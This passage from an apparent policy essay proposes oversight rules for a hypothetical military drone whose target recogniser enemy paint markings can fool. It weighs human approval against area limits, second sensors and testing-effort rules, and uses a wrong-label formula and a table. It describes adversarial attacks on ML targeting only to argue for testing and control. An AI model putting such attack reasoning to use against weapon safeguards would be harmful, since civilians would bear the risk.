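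General principles leave difficult judgements to people who may not be equipped to make them. Blanchard and colleagues criticise American guidance for this and consider it unacceptable, in a field as risky as defence, to leave ethical decisions entirely to local developers and operators. They also cite a survey in which software engineering students and professional developers who had read a code of ethics did not answer significantly differently from those who had not. The survey only modestly supports a fixed rule, because answering a survey is different from working under an order that an auditor will enforce.

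A rule written in advance would also help people resist pressure. Suppose the army has promised the drone to a brigade by June, the enemy is advancing, and approving each strike slows the brigade down. If a general wants the automatic mode, the risk owner could point to a published limit that the drone exceeds, instead of having to defend a personal judgement. The French committee warned of a related temptation in 2021, saying that leaders might use partly autonomous weapons without full justification because doing so puts none of their own soldiers at risk.

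Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who include a researcher at the US Army War College, propose a different trigger. They want enhanced oversight for any military system that depends on machine learning that brings risks such as misidentifying targets, and that contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force. The lethal-force criterion applies whether or not a human oversees the system, so an army could not escape scrutiny by adding an approving officer. In France, by contrast, adding the officer might free the drone from the SALIA guarantees.

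However, their trigger depends on the type of system, not on how it performs. The drone would meet both criteria both before and after anyone discovered the marking, so the finding would change nothing. The proposal ensures that someone looks closely at the drone. A link to test results would also affect what that person may decide.

### The case against

A fixed threshold could punish the teams that test most thoroughly. Imagine that one in every 50 possible markings pushes the false-label rate above 5 per cent. A team that tries five markings at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding one:

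$$1-0.98^{5}\approx 0.10 \qquad\qquad 1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87$$

A team that tries 100 has an 87 per cent chance. The first team would probably keep its automatic mode and the second would probably lose it, even though their drones were equally vulnerable. Blanchard and colleagues warn more generally that measuring compliance only with numbers is likely to make it superficial. A threshold therefore needs a rule about how hard the testers must try, and ideally testers who do not work for the project.

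The threshold might also require the wrong remedy. In experiments, people who had no evidence of their own often deferred to a machine's wrong answer, so approval may be a weak safeguard. In the hypothetical case, a hurried officer approves 150 wrong labels. If the commander instead barred the drone from the roads where 900 of the 1,000 lorries travel, the automatic mode would produce 30 wrong labels. A rule that required approval would make the army choose the more dangerous arrangement, or at least let it rely on approval without restricting where the drone operates.

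Other measures may work even better. A second sensor that measures something other than colour could reject most of the marked lorries without tiring. The army could also decide not to use the drone in towns, or at all. A rule about minimum human control would steer projects away from these options, because adding an officer would satisfy the rule and is usually quicker than adding a radar.

Another difficulty is that a ship's defences may have only seconds to stop a missile, so requiring approval would amount to a ban on using them. In such cases, Boardman and McNeish write, commanders can replace live supervision by restricting where and when a system works, programming its responses to particular situations, and setting criteria for disabling it or aborting its mission. For the drone, one such criterion might stop automatic strikes if the number of military labels in a district suddenly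 rose from 60 a day to 350. That would catch this attack, although an enemy who knew the criterion could paint lorries just to switch the drone off.

How much error is acceptable also depends on the place. In the original text of its 2021 opinion, the Comité d'éthique de la défense suggested that firing on a craft that had entered an exclusion zone might seem legitimate, depending on how certain the forces were of avoiding collateral damage. A 30 per cent false-label rate should put fewer civilians at risk in such a zone, where few should be present, than on a road full of lorries. In its later opinion on AI, the committee added that efforts to ensure sufficient human control should not restrict a system so much that the forces lose its benefits.

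These objections are strong against a rule that requires human approval in response to every bad result, but much weaker against one that limits the harm and lets the project team choose how to stay within the limit.

### A conditional rule

Such a rule could have five parts:

1. Before testing, the official who owns the risk writes down the largest acceptable value of *W* for each area of use. An independent team decides how much effort the testers must put into fooling the system.
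2. If the automatic mode exceeds that value under the worst attack the testers find, the drone may not use the mode in that area.
3. The project may propose any mix of limits, sensors and human checks that keeps *W* within the maximum. A human check counts only at the rate that officers achieved in trials with manipulated pictures and a realistic workload.
4. If no mix succeeds, the army does not use the drone for that task, unless a more senior person outside the project signs a waiver that gives reasons and an expiry date.
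5. Anyone who discovers a new attack, in a laboratory or in the field, reports it to the risk owner, who must repeat the calculation and tell the crews the result.

A person still sets the maximum and signs any waiver, which follows the advice of the Comité d'éthique de la défense that humans must continue to assess risks and decide whether to accept them.

Suppose that the risk owner accepts at most one surviving wrong label in a district with 1,000 civilian lorries. Suppose also that a second sensor rejects 95 per cent of false labels, and that its errors are independent of the officer's. With the second sensor, the formula becomes:

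$$W = N \times f \times (1-s) \times (1-d)$$

where *s* is the share of false labels that the sensor rejects.

| Arrangement | Lorries within reach | *W* under the known marking | *W* if a new marking always fools the recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole district, automatic | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Whole district, careful officer | 1,000 | 30 | 100 |
| Away from roads, second sensor, automatic | 100 | 1.5 | 5 |
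| Away from roads, second sensor, hurried officer | 100 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Closed military zone, second sensor, automatic | 10 | 0.15 | 0.5 |

The same test result leads to a different rule on officer approval in each of three areas. The drone may not operate across the whole district, even if a careful officer approves each target. Away from roads, it may strike only with that approval, because the limits and the sensor are not quite enough by themselves. In the closed zone, where perhaps ten lorries stray in, it may use its automatic mode without approval.

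The rule would also have restricted the drone before anyone found the marking, because at an ordinary error rate of 1 per cent the automatic mode produces ten wrong labels across the district, ten times the maximum.

The last column of the table, which assumes the recogniser fails completely, is useful because the testers cannot know what the enemy will try next. Only the closed zone stays within the maximum in that case, since its safety comes mostly from the absence of civilians. A cautious risk owner could require every automatic mode to pass this harsher test. The result would still depend on the second sensor and on the drone staying inside the zone, so the testers would have to attack the sensor and the navigation system as well.

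The rule has several weaknesses. The formula cannot set the maximum, which is a moral and military judgement, and a low average would not make any particular strike lawful. A project could make its results look better by underestimating the number of lorries in an area. The formula also ignores military vehicles that a pattern hides from the recogniser, so the army would need a separate limit for missed targets. An enemy who learned the maximum could work out how many lorries it had to mark to ground the drone, which is a reason to withhold the figure from the public but not from auditors.

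A British project could adopt such a rule under JSP 936, which leaves performance targets to each project. The directive's unpublished risk toolkit may already contain something similar.

Missile defence is the hardest case for the rule. If a navy can close the airspace around a ship, almost no civilian aircraft will be within reach, and the rule allows the ship to fire automatically. If airliners keep flying nearby and the enemy can make one look like a missile, the rule forbids automatic fire even though the crew may die, because *W* counts only the harm from firing. The waiver exists for such cases, but the navy would have to decide whether to grant it before the voyage, since nobody could do so in the seconds after a missile appeared.
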